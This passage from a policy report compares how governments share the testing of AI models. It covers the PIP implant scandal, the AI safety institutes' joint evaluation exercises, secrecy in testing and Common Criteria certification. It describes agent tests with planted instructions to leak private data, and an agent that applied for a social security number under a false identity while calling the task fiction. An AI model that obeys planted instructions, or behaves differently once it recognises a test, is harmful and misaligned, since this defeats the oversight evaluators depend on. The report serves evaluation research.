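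French government inspectors found the gel during a two-day visit in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Tens of thousands of women abroad were also affected, and estimates of the worldwide total run as high as 400,000. A criminal court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for deceiving the women and defrauding TÜV.

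### Who had to pay

PIP was insolvent, so the women sued its certifier, TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. Courts in Germany had meanwhile rejected a €40,000 claim by a patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. The German appeal court held that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough if nothing looked suspicious.

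In Schmitt's case, the EU court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left compensation to national courts.

In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix this time ruled against TÜV. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in total. It rejected 6,205 other claims because the women's papers did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV and its French sister company liable, but only for part of the period.

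The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that both companies had been at fault, but found that each appeal court had contradicted itself about when their liability began. The court in Aix had made them liable from April 2001, before the fraud began. The court in Paris had made them liable from September 2006, although the missing purchases of 2004 were already a warning. Thirteen years after the inspectors' visit, the courts were still working out how much TÜV owed.

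### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP deceived its certifier, but in 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would treat a maker whose own documents showed a danger. They invented a Chinese manufacturer and an all-metal hip replacement, similar in design to hips that had released harmful metal into patients' bodies, and approached notified bodies in several countries. At least one was prepared to approve the hip.

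A handful of approaches cannot show how common such laxity was. But a maker needed only one lax body, because a certificate from any body was valid in every member state. Suppose there are 80 bodies, each independently having a 2% chance of approving a particular unsafe device. The device has a 2% chance of approval if an official assigns the maker to one body at random, but about an 80% chance if the maker can apply to one after another until one agrees (1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 0.80). A real maker would not need 80 applications, since consultants soon learn which bodies are lax.

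### Fewer bodies and stricter rules

From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority when it examined a notified body, in what were called *joint assessments*. Previously, the home country had supervised its notified bodies alone. Within a few years the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60, as some lost their designation and others gave up the work.

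A 2017 regulation made joint assessments permanent. A team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from other states. Notified bodies must now audit each maker of higher-risk devices at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. As a rule, the same lead auditor may not audit a maker for more than three years running. A maker that applies to a new body must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or another body refused, which makes it harder to shop around. Makers still choose and pay the body, although it must publish its standard fees.

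The French medical journal Prescrire expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect. The new rules also caused a shortage of testers, because every notified body had to qualify again. Only about 20 had done so when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Thousands of older devices needed new certificates, and some makers threatened to withdraw products that hospitals depended on. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. About 50 bodies had qualified by December 2025, when the Commission proposed to simplify the rules, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

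This counts against the claim that private testing capacity grows with demand. Demand was enormous and device makers were willing to pay, but testers could not start work until officials had examined them. If governments accredited AI testers as strictly, a similar queue for accreditation would probably form.

### Payment and supervision

The PIP scandal gives some support to the view that makers should not pay their testers. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling from the same day, describes how auditors from TÜV's French company played down the faults they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to PIP. A firm that wants to keep a client might well behave like this.

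But the courts held TÜV liable for a lack of vigilance and did not find that its fees had caused the lapse. Public inspectors who visit the same factory every year can also become too friendly with its managers. A state-funded tester would probably have missed the gel too if it had announced every visit and never compared purchases with production. The French inspectors who found the gel were independent of PIP, but they also had official powers and had come to look for a problem.

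The reforms after 2012 offer better evidence about supervision, because the EU tightened supervision without changing how the testing bodies were paid. Many bodies disappeared once foreign experts began to examine them, which suggests that home authorities had been tolerating weak ones. The reforms do not show that payment by the maker is harmless, because no member state tried a different way of paying.

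The hip investigation points to a problem with letting makers choose their own testers. The clearinghouse would remove that choice, though developers would still pay for the testing. Under the White House Accord, companies both choose and pay their auditors, and the published terms mention no supervisor. Even in 2004, the EU had more safeguards, since notified bodies needed a state's designation and normally had to carry liability insurance.

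An AI auditor could be deceived much as TÜV was. A developer might show it one version of a model and run another, or fail to disclose a stronger internal model. The closest equivalent to the records of PIP's gel purchases is probably the record of how a developer uses its computers, which Brundage and colleagues include among the things auditors should see. If a company says it has trained two large models but has used enough computing power for three, its auditor should ask what the rest was used for.

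Joint assessment may be the easiest part of the European system for allies to copy. If Japanese and Canadian experts had helped to examine a British audit firm, their governments would have more reason to trust its reports, and none of them would need access to a developer's model. The allies would also have to decide who can sue the firm. The Cour de cassation allowed women and distributors outside the EU to claim against TÜV, on the ground that they too had trusted the CE mark. An AI auditor whose reports ten governments accept could face claims from all ten countries, which would encourage it to be careful but might make it hard to insure.

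## Do different testers get comparable results? The AI institutes' joint exercises

Allies need comparable results whether they share a laboratory, recognise each other's reports or accredit the same private firm. The Network's members have run three joint exercises on this problem, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The models they tested are now far behind the frontier, so the results are out of date, but it is still useful to know how much the scores changed when the testers used different methods.

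### One model, three scores

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They used three public sets of questions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model will make something up. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. The first two were already too easy for the best models, but the institutes mainly wanted to practise testing together.

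On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The results should have been simple to compare, because every problem has one correct number as its answer. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples.

The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to two settings. One was the limit on how many tokens the model could write. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before giving its answer. The other was the parser, the code that picks the answer out of the model's text. For example, if a model writes "$18.00" and the parser accepts only "18", a correct answer counts as wrong. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

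| Institute | GSM8K after the fix (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore might never have noticed the fault on its own, since 89.9% was a believable score. Even after the fix, the British result was 1.6 points below the American one. If the ± figures are standard errors, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.8 points, so a small difference in method may have remained. The British institute apparently used different examples.

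On SQuAD2.0 the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose, and the American score came out more than nine points above the British. Nobody had made a mistake. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer has three words, and the model gives those three and three more. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67, although a human reader would probably accept the answer. Detailed instructions can get a model to answer in a form that scores better. The Americans spent extra time on their prompt, which partly explains their higher score.

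Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers gave it English reasoning examples for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), at a meeting in Paris. They tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on about 700 prompts concerning privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Members translated these from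 English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts.

Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then marked the same answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the human marks, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, although on privacy they did worse in English.

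The human markers and the automated judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

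Humans were not always consistent either, and some changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Two institutes using the same automated judge could get matching scores, but they would share its mistakes. An ally relying on the Japanese results, for instance, would need to know whether a person had checked them.

Some disagreements have no single right answer because local conditions differ. The Canadian institute marked the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test respect for copyright using T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. With more serious risks, too, the same output may be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another because infrastructure and likely attackers differ, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual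 Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain tested Mistral Large in two languages on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, running each task ten times. It also ran the model on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The members had agreed on prompts and software in advance, so they had much less to reconcile than in the pilot.

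Agreeing on methods made the work faster, but the members learned less about whether different institutes would get the same result, because one institute now ran most of each test. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests in slightly different computing environments. The published results for the other languages came from a single run in Singapore. Trial runs in a few languages had given reasonably consistent totals.

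### Agents and their tools

In July 2025 every member except the United States took part in a test of agents, which are models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the Network's largest exercise so far. Testers can differ in many more ways when they test agents, because the tools, the simulated surroundings and the instructions can all affect the outcome.

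#### Fraud and leaked information

Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of private information. It tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting messages from a file when one of them contained a password.

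An agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the planted instructions and did the innocent tasks safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller about 23%. With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

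The scores also mixed safety with competence. On leaks of private information, the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts suspected that it was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. In another case, a model failed a harmless task because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The French institute recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task because a single total was hard to interpret.

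Automated judges did worse here than in the multilingual exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. One judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of cases on average and the other on about 28%. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the judges classified the request as harmless.

#### Hacking tasks and their settings

Britain led the cybersecurity part. Its institute worked with the EU's AI Office and Australia to test two more models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They agreed on common starting settings, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings to see which ones mattered. Australia also drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including two security companies, according to *Advancing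 methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | By far the largest effect: Model E solved about 68% of Intercode but only about 10% of Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | From the lowest setting to the highest, Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39% of its value; Model F's changed little |
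| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Results became steadier up to about five attempts, then improved little |
| Removal of the Python or command-line tool | Slightly fewer successes, but far more tokens used, because the models found workarounds |
| Prompt | Small falls with more elaborate prompts, not statistically significant overall |

This is fairly good news for comparability, since two institutes that chose slightly different prompts or token limits would usually have reached similar scores. The exceptions are a risk because it is hard to predict which setting will matter for which model.

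The published report contradicts itself on the most important exception. Its statistical analysis found that higher temperature reduced Model E's performance, but its list of lessons attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the attribution to Model F. Someone probably swapped two labels. An ally that received only the summary would have learned the wrong lesson and needed the underlying results to notice the error.

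Faults in the tasks were another problem. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Another needed an online file that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A search of the logs found signs of similar faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Comparing scores between institutes would not have revealed these faults, so someone has to read the transcripts.

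### What Britain and America shared about unreleased models

All three exercises relied mainly on models that anyone could download, but the British and American institutes have also worked together on unreleased ones. UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in June 2024 and passed its results to the Americans, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. Both institutes tested the upgraded version, which Anthropic released that October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presents this as a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber and software abilities and of safeguards, then shared their results.

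The US and UK institutes did much the same with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, with the British methods and results for software in their own chapters. OpenAI noted in its own safety report on the model that it had not included the institutes' findings.

Dividing the work this way gave each government evidence on more risks than it could have examined alone. But the institutes learned less about whether they could reproduce each other's results, because they mostly ran different tests. A small overlap, perhaps one set of tasks that both institutes ran, would have shown whether their other results deserved the same trust, though repeating a partner's test may seem wasteful when access is short.

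### What the members have agreed since

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators that covers the use of existing tests.

Its central rule on comparability is that testers should always score different models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on their purpose. They should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know which model performs best on that prompt, but may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know the most each can do. The SQuAD2.0 results show why testers have to report which approach they took.

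Evaluators should not adjust their prompts on the questions they will use for the final score, because they may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The guide suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the full set and keeping the last 20–30% for the result. With a set of 100 questions, that might leave 22 for the final score. If the model answers half of those correctly, the 95% margin is about 21 points either way, far too wide to compare two similar models. The guide says the percentages are only a starting point, and a larger set would ease the problem.

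Much of the other advice is about keeping records. Evaluators should keep full logs and note the model version, the settings, the exact code and the company that hosts the model. Noting the host matters because it may run a compressed or badly configured version of the model. Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators should also check automated judges against human grading.

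The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but it means testers will look harder for faults when their results differ from the developer's than when they agree. An inflated score that matches the developer's claim may therefore go unexamined.

The guide does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, assessments that need specialist experts, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. Some of the most important questions about a frontier model fall in these areas, so the guide is a foundation for mutual recognition but not nearly enough on its own.

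Some questions remain open even within that scope. According to UK AISI, members had not agreed in February how flexible a common report template should be, and the July guide does not settle which steps a tester with little money may skip. As an answer, the French institute proposed in Seoul that testers first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then run cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Allies facing different decisions could then reasonably run different tests.

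The members plan to test agents next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) looked for joint exercises published by October 2026 and found none later than the one in July 2025. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in the summer of 2026, but without the other members.

### Who runs a shared test

Taking part in a shared test does not necessarily give a country control over it. Adan and colleagues examined this by recording what each of the ten member institutes did in each of the three exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the last exercise.

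| Institute | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya marked and analysed Kiswahili answers. In the later agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya could have repeated the test or continued it later. Canada, a much richer country, was in nearly the same position, so money alone does not explain the pattern.

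These findings rest on public documents, and Adan and colleagues interpret them cautiously. Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, so the lack of a record does not prove that Kenya or Canada never ran a model. Either country may also have chosen its role. The pilot report names only the three leading institutes, so the other seven members' roles in the pilot are unknown. Three researchers agreed on each classification through discussion and did not publish a statistical measure of how often they initially disagreed.

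Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the institutes best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. They don't claim that one caused the other, and the evidence for a link is mixed. Singapore led that part of the exercise and analysed the Hindi results itself. In the multilingual exercise, the automated judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, while Kiswahili was among the four languages where the judge's scores differed from people's on no more than 5% of answers. A shortage of training text may partly explain the unreliable scoring in Telugu.

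Who controls the tests still matters for trust, because a government that has only marked answers produced on another country's computers cannot easily tell whether a setting was wrong. Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one category of tests, including its scoring, and to get models and computing power directly. Results would be harder to compare if every member chose its own scoring, but members could agree on common scoring and still let several institutes run the models. This would give Kenya and Canada practice and provide the independent repetition that the later exercises mostly lacked.

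### Is AI evaluation too immature to pool?

UK AISI described agent testing as a "developing science" when it published the July 2025 results. That could be a reason for allies to wait before adopting a common standard. An early standard would spread any error to every member and might discourage testers from looking for something better. The institutes are still discovering that a file name can decide a result, whereas engineers had been measuring ships' bearings long before NATO built a shared range for it.

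A deeper problem than faulty tasks is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. During the agent exercise, the testers asked an agent to create a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, and described the task as an exercise involving a fictional character. Seah and colleagues found at least two cases of this kind for the larger model and five for the smaller in English alone. In some cases the simulated tools made it obvious that the situation was not real, but other cases had no such explanation.

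Such a result is hard to interpret. The agent might have refused in real life, or it might have used the apparent simulation as an excuse. Two institutes could also get different results from the same model because one built a more convincing simulation. The Network's guide asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but warns that a model may do so without writing that it has. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised a test. If every institute's tests are recognisable, the institutes could all wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

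Similar doubts apply to whole risk assessments. In October 2026 METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought the conclusion was probably right, but was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. An ally that accepted such an assessment would be relying on methods that might miss a higher risk.

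All this is a strong reason not to recognise another country's general verdict that a model is safe, but a much weaker one not to test together. Singapore corrected its GSM8K score because two other institutes had run the same test, and the agent exercise revealed faults in public tasks because several teams divided up the transcripts. An institute working alone has just as many immature methods and fewer people to notice when they fail. The objection therefore supports pooling where institutes build some of their tests separately and regularly repeat a sample of each other's work. Aviation authorities already audit a sample of the approvals they accept, even though they have far better measurements.

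### Could a reference model calibrate the institutes?

AI institutes could use a reference model much as ammunition laboratories use reference cartridges. They would choose a model with published weights, agree on what it should score on a given test, and have every institute run it alongside each new model. Weights do not wear out, and every institute can hold an identical copy.

Agreeing on expected scores in advance would be a good way to detect testing faults. If the institutes had agreed before the pilot that Llama should score 96.4% on GSM8K, Singapore would have seen at once that 89.9% was too low and looked for the fault.

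Using the difference as a correction is much riskier. Singapore would have added 6.5 points to every new model's score, but the fault depended partly on how much a model wrote and how it formatted its answers. A model that wrote briefly and in the expected format might have lost nothing. If it had scored 95%, the correction would have raised its score to an impossible 101.5%. Correcting the odds of success instead of the percentage would keep the score below 100%, at about 98.3%, but that would still be wrong for a model that had lost nothing.

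In the agent exercise, the testers ran Models E and F on Intercode with their usual prompt and with one that asked for more explicit reasoning.

| Average success on Intercode (%) | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| Prompt asking for explicit reasoning | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| Difference | −5.5 | −0.9 |

An institute that used the second prompt and took Model F as its reference would find that its scores were 0.9 points too low, and would correct Model E's score from 62.0 to 62.9. That is still 4.6 points below the 67.5 that Model E scored with the usual prompt. If the institute took Model E as its reference instead, it would add 5.5 points to Model F's score and get 61.1, which is 4.6 points too high. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the overall analysis found no significant effect from prompts. A correction would carry any chance error into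 every later result.

The same fault can affect two models quite differently, because models differ in how much they write, how they use tools, how they respond to randomness and perhaps in whether they recognise a test. A reference model also goes out of date. If it fails every task that a new model can do, its score of zero does not show whether the institute set up those tasks properly.

Institutes could reduce these problems by using several reference models of different strengths and styles, and replacing some each year. If all the models scored low at one institute, the fault would probably be in the set-up. If only one model did, the institute's method did not suit that type of model. In either case, the testers should find the cause and run the test again, as the three institutes did with GSM8K, instead of adjusting the score.

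For scoring, a better reference item might be a fixed collection of transcripts that experts from several countries have already marked. Each institute could have its automated judge and human markers score the transcripts, then publish how often they agreed with the experts. Because every institute would score the same transcripts, any difference would come from the marking. The collection would need examples in each language that the institutes test, and the experts would have to label some cases as disputed where national law or custom differs. The thousands of answers that members marked by hand in the multilingual and agent exercises are a start on such a collection.

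## Can allies test what they may not see?

In their joint exercises, the institutes could trace odd scores to their causes because they read each other's transcripts and ran the same models. When the model is unreleased or the tests are secret, someone usually has a good reason to forbid that access. An ally then has to decide how much to trust a test it could not observe.

### Four secrets

An AI test can expose four kinds of secret, and each has different owners.

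| Secret | Who wants to keep it | From whom | Who needs some of it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and training methods | The developer | Rivals, thieves, foreign governments | Testers who study more than the model's outward behaviour |
| Knowledge of threats | Intelligence services | Adversaries, developers, many allies | The people who write the tests |
| Test questions | The tester | Developers and the public | Anyone who wants to repeat the test |
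| Weaknesses that a test finds | The developer and the tester | Attackers | The developer, and allies that use the model |

A test can reveal knowledge about threats even if nobody hands over a document. If an institute asks to test whether a model can attack a particular make of water-pump controller, the developer can guess what worries the intelligence services.

Test questions lose their value if they get into a developer's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 private tasks. If 20 tasks leak and the model learns all 20 answers, it will score about 52 (the 20, plus 40% of the other 80). An evaluator who saw only the score could not tell that the extra 12 or so points came from the leak. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind article, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare such a model to a student who has seen the exam paper.

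If a test finds a weakness, such as a way past a model's safeguards, the developer needs to hear about it quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases of such work. Other allies also have an interest in knowing, since their hospitals and banks may use the same model, but each extra recipient increases the risk that the method will leak. Testers can share much more once the developer has fixed the weakness.

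### How the Common Criteria protects makers' secrets

Governments faced similar problems when they began to certify software and hardware as secure. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives. The governments that use it have agreed to recognise each other's certificates.

A maker first writes down what its product protects and against which threats, and chooses how deep the evaluation should go. It then hires a laboratory licensed by the national scheme. The laboratory tests the product and studies confidential evidence, such as design documents. A national certification body oversees the laboratory's work and, if it is satisfied, issues a certificate and publishes a report. Other governments, and buyers in dozens of countries, can rely on the certificate and the report without seeing the confidential evidence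 behind them.

Evaluations have seven levels of depth. At level 2, the laboratory works mainly from a description of the product's interfaces and basic design, and runs its own tests. From level 4 up, it also reads source code or the hardware equivalent.

Under an arrangement from May 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. They replaced it with a narrower one in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by BSI, Germany's information security agency, members now recognise certificates only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile is a set of requirements that governments, makers and laboratories have written together for one type of product, such as network equipment. A government may still accept a higher-level certificate from abroad, but it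 doesn't have to.

General recognition therefore stops below the level at which laboratories start to read source code. The limit probably has more to do with comparability than with secrecy. Laboratories that run the same prescribed tests should get similar results, but experts looking for flaws in a million lines of code may not. The exception for agreed profiles fits this explanation, because members rely on each other more when they have settled in advance what to test.

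Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate when they are considering a product to protect classified information, but only for that use. A ministry can therefore buy a foreign-certified firewall for its public website and insist on a national evaluation of the same firewall for its secret network. An earlier text of the Common Criteria arrangement, from before the 2014 limit, already contained this exception.

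The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. About half issue certificates, and the rest, including Cyprus and Bangladesh, only use those issued by other members. Britain still recognises certificates but stopped issuing them in 2019 because its cyber security agency thought evaluating single products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand from makers. Recognition lets a country do without its own laboratories, but without them it will find it harder to tell when a partner's work is poor.

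### A smaller group that goes deeper

Some European governments agreed to recognise more. The parties to SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) were government bodies from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They recognised certificates up to level 4, and higher-level certificates for types of technology they had agreed on separately.

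The agreement excluded purely commercial certification bodies because it depended on trust between government organisations. Before a country's certification body could join, the others observed it at work in a "shadow certification" and had to accept it unanimously. Two or more experienced members were supposed to reassess it at least every five years after that. The Common Criteria arrangement has similar checks, but this agreement also required a body that wanted recognition above level 4 to prove its competence in the technology concerned.

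Even in this small group, a laboratory, certification body or government could pass on a company's commercial secrets only with the company's written consent. Members focused on checking each other's testers and left the evidence with whoever already held it. SOG-IS also kept the exception for classified information, and a member could refuse to recognise a certificate if discussion failed to settle a dispute over it.

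### Encryption and the second evaluator

Allies have the most to lose from a bad test of the equipment that encrypts classified messages. If one country's device has a hidden flaw, an enemy may be able to read every allied message that passes through it.

NATO encourages the use of Common Criteria certificates for ordinary commercial security products. But its *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) requires that a product certified against a protection profile for NATO's use be certified in a NATO country, under a competent national authority. A NATO board decides case by case whether to approve the use of a certificate from a non-NATO partner country.

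Encryption products for classified information come under separate rules. NATO lists one in its catalogue only if a member's national security authority has approved it for release, and some also need approval from NATO's Military Committee. NATO has published little about the evaluation itself, and the clearest public description is from a manufacturer, Sectra. Its *Certifications and approvals* explains that the Dutch communications security agency evaluates Sectra's products first. Once the Netherlands has approved a product for its own use, the documentation goes to SECAN, NATO's evaluation agency, and, for the EU, to a second evaluator.

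The EU publishes the names of its evaluators. The Council of the EU's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* includes ELCRODAT 6-2, a German device that encrypts ISDN telephone lines. Germany's BSI evaluated it, the Dutch agency then did a second evaluation, and the EU has approved it for information up to SECRET. Other member states rely on both evaluations, one of them by a country that did not make the device.

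### Do governments recognise less as the stakes rise?

These schemes seem to form a pattern in which governments accept less from each other as a mistake becomes more costly.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, since 2014 | 36 participants | Certificates up to level 2, or against an agreed profile |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | Government bodies from eight European countries | Certificates up to level 4, and higher for some technologies |
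| NATO, commercial security products | Members of the alliance | National certification, checked against NATO's own requirements |
| EU, encryption for classified information | EU member states | National evaluation plus a second one by another state |

The pattern is only partly right. Countries are less willing to accept another country's result unseen when the equipment is more sensitive, and for the most sensitive equipment, one country's evaluation is not enough. But the countries that evaluate such equipment also share more with each other. The Dutch evaluators of a German encryption device presumably learn far more about it than any Common Criteria member learns from a foreign certificate.

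Governments seem to be most careful about relying on each other's tests where the evidence is secret and a failure would be hard to notice. Danger alone does not make them this careful. Soldiers' lives depend on NATO's ammunition, yet every ally accepts the same symbol on the box, and aviation authorities accept most of each other's findings on airliners that carry hundreds of people. An ally that examines a cartridge or an airliner learns few secrets, and failures in either are usually visible. A flaw in an encryption device, by contrast, may stay hidden for years, and someone who finds it has a reason to keep quiet.

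This is a small set of schemes, and governments may have closer arrangements that they do not publish. But tests of whether a frontier model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons resemble the encryption case more than the ammunition case. For such tests, a second evaluation by one trusted ally may be more useful than a summary sent to all ten members of the Network.

### Three ordinary ways to test a closed model

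The most common way to test a model is through an interface, which protects the developer's weights well but exposes the test questions to the developer. Developers can promise by contract not to record the questions, and Isaac and colleagues write that such promises and "zero-logging protocols" have long kept outside tests confidential. But a tester usually cannot confirm that logging is off. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing fail to protect both sides, and protect evaluators' secrets least.

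Testers get a closer look on the developer's premises, where they can study the weights, internal records and unfinished models without taking anything away. This access may become more important, because UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. But an intelligence service is unlikely to take classified threat information into a company's offices, and the company may be able to watch which tests its visitors run. If the laboratory is abroad, the visitors also need the host government's permission.

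At a secured government site, the tester can use secret questions and threat knowledge freely, but the developer bears the risk that a thief could steal a model worth billions. The site would also need enough advanced chips to run the model, and staff who could keep rival developers' secrets apart. Hosting allied testers at a site in the developer's home country would avoid sending the weights abroad, but the testers would have to trust the host government with their questions.

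### Testing inside a sealed computer

A fourth way is protected computing, which aims to let one party test another's model without either seeing the other's secret. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The hardware encrypts what is in the enclave's memory, so that even the people who operate the machine should be unable to read it. A typical evaluation goes like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run in the enclave, including what it may send out at the end.
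2. The operator starts the enclave, and the hardware produces a signed record that identifies the program it has loaded. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on.
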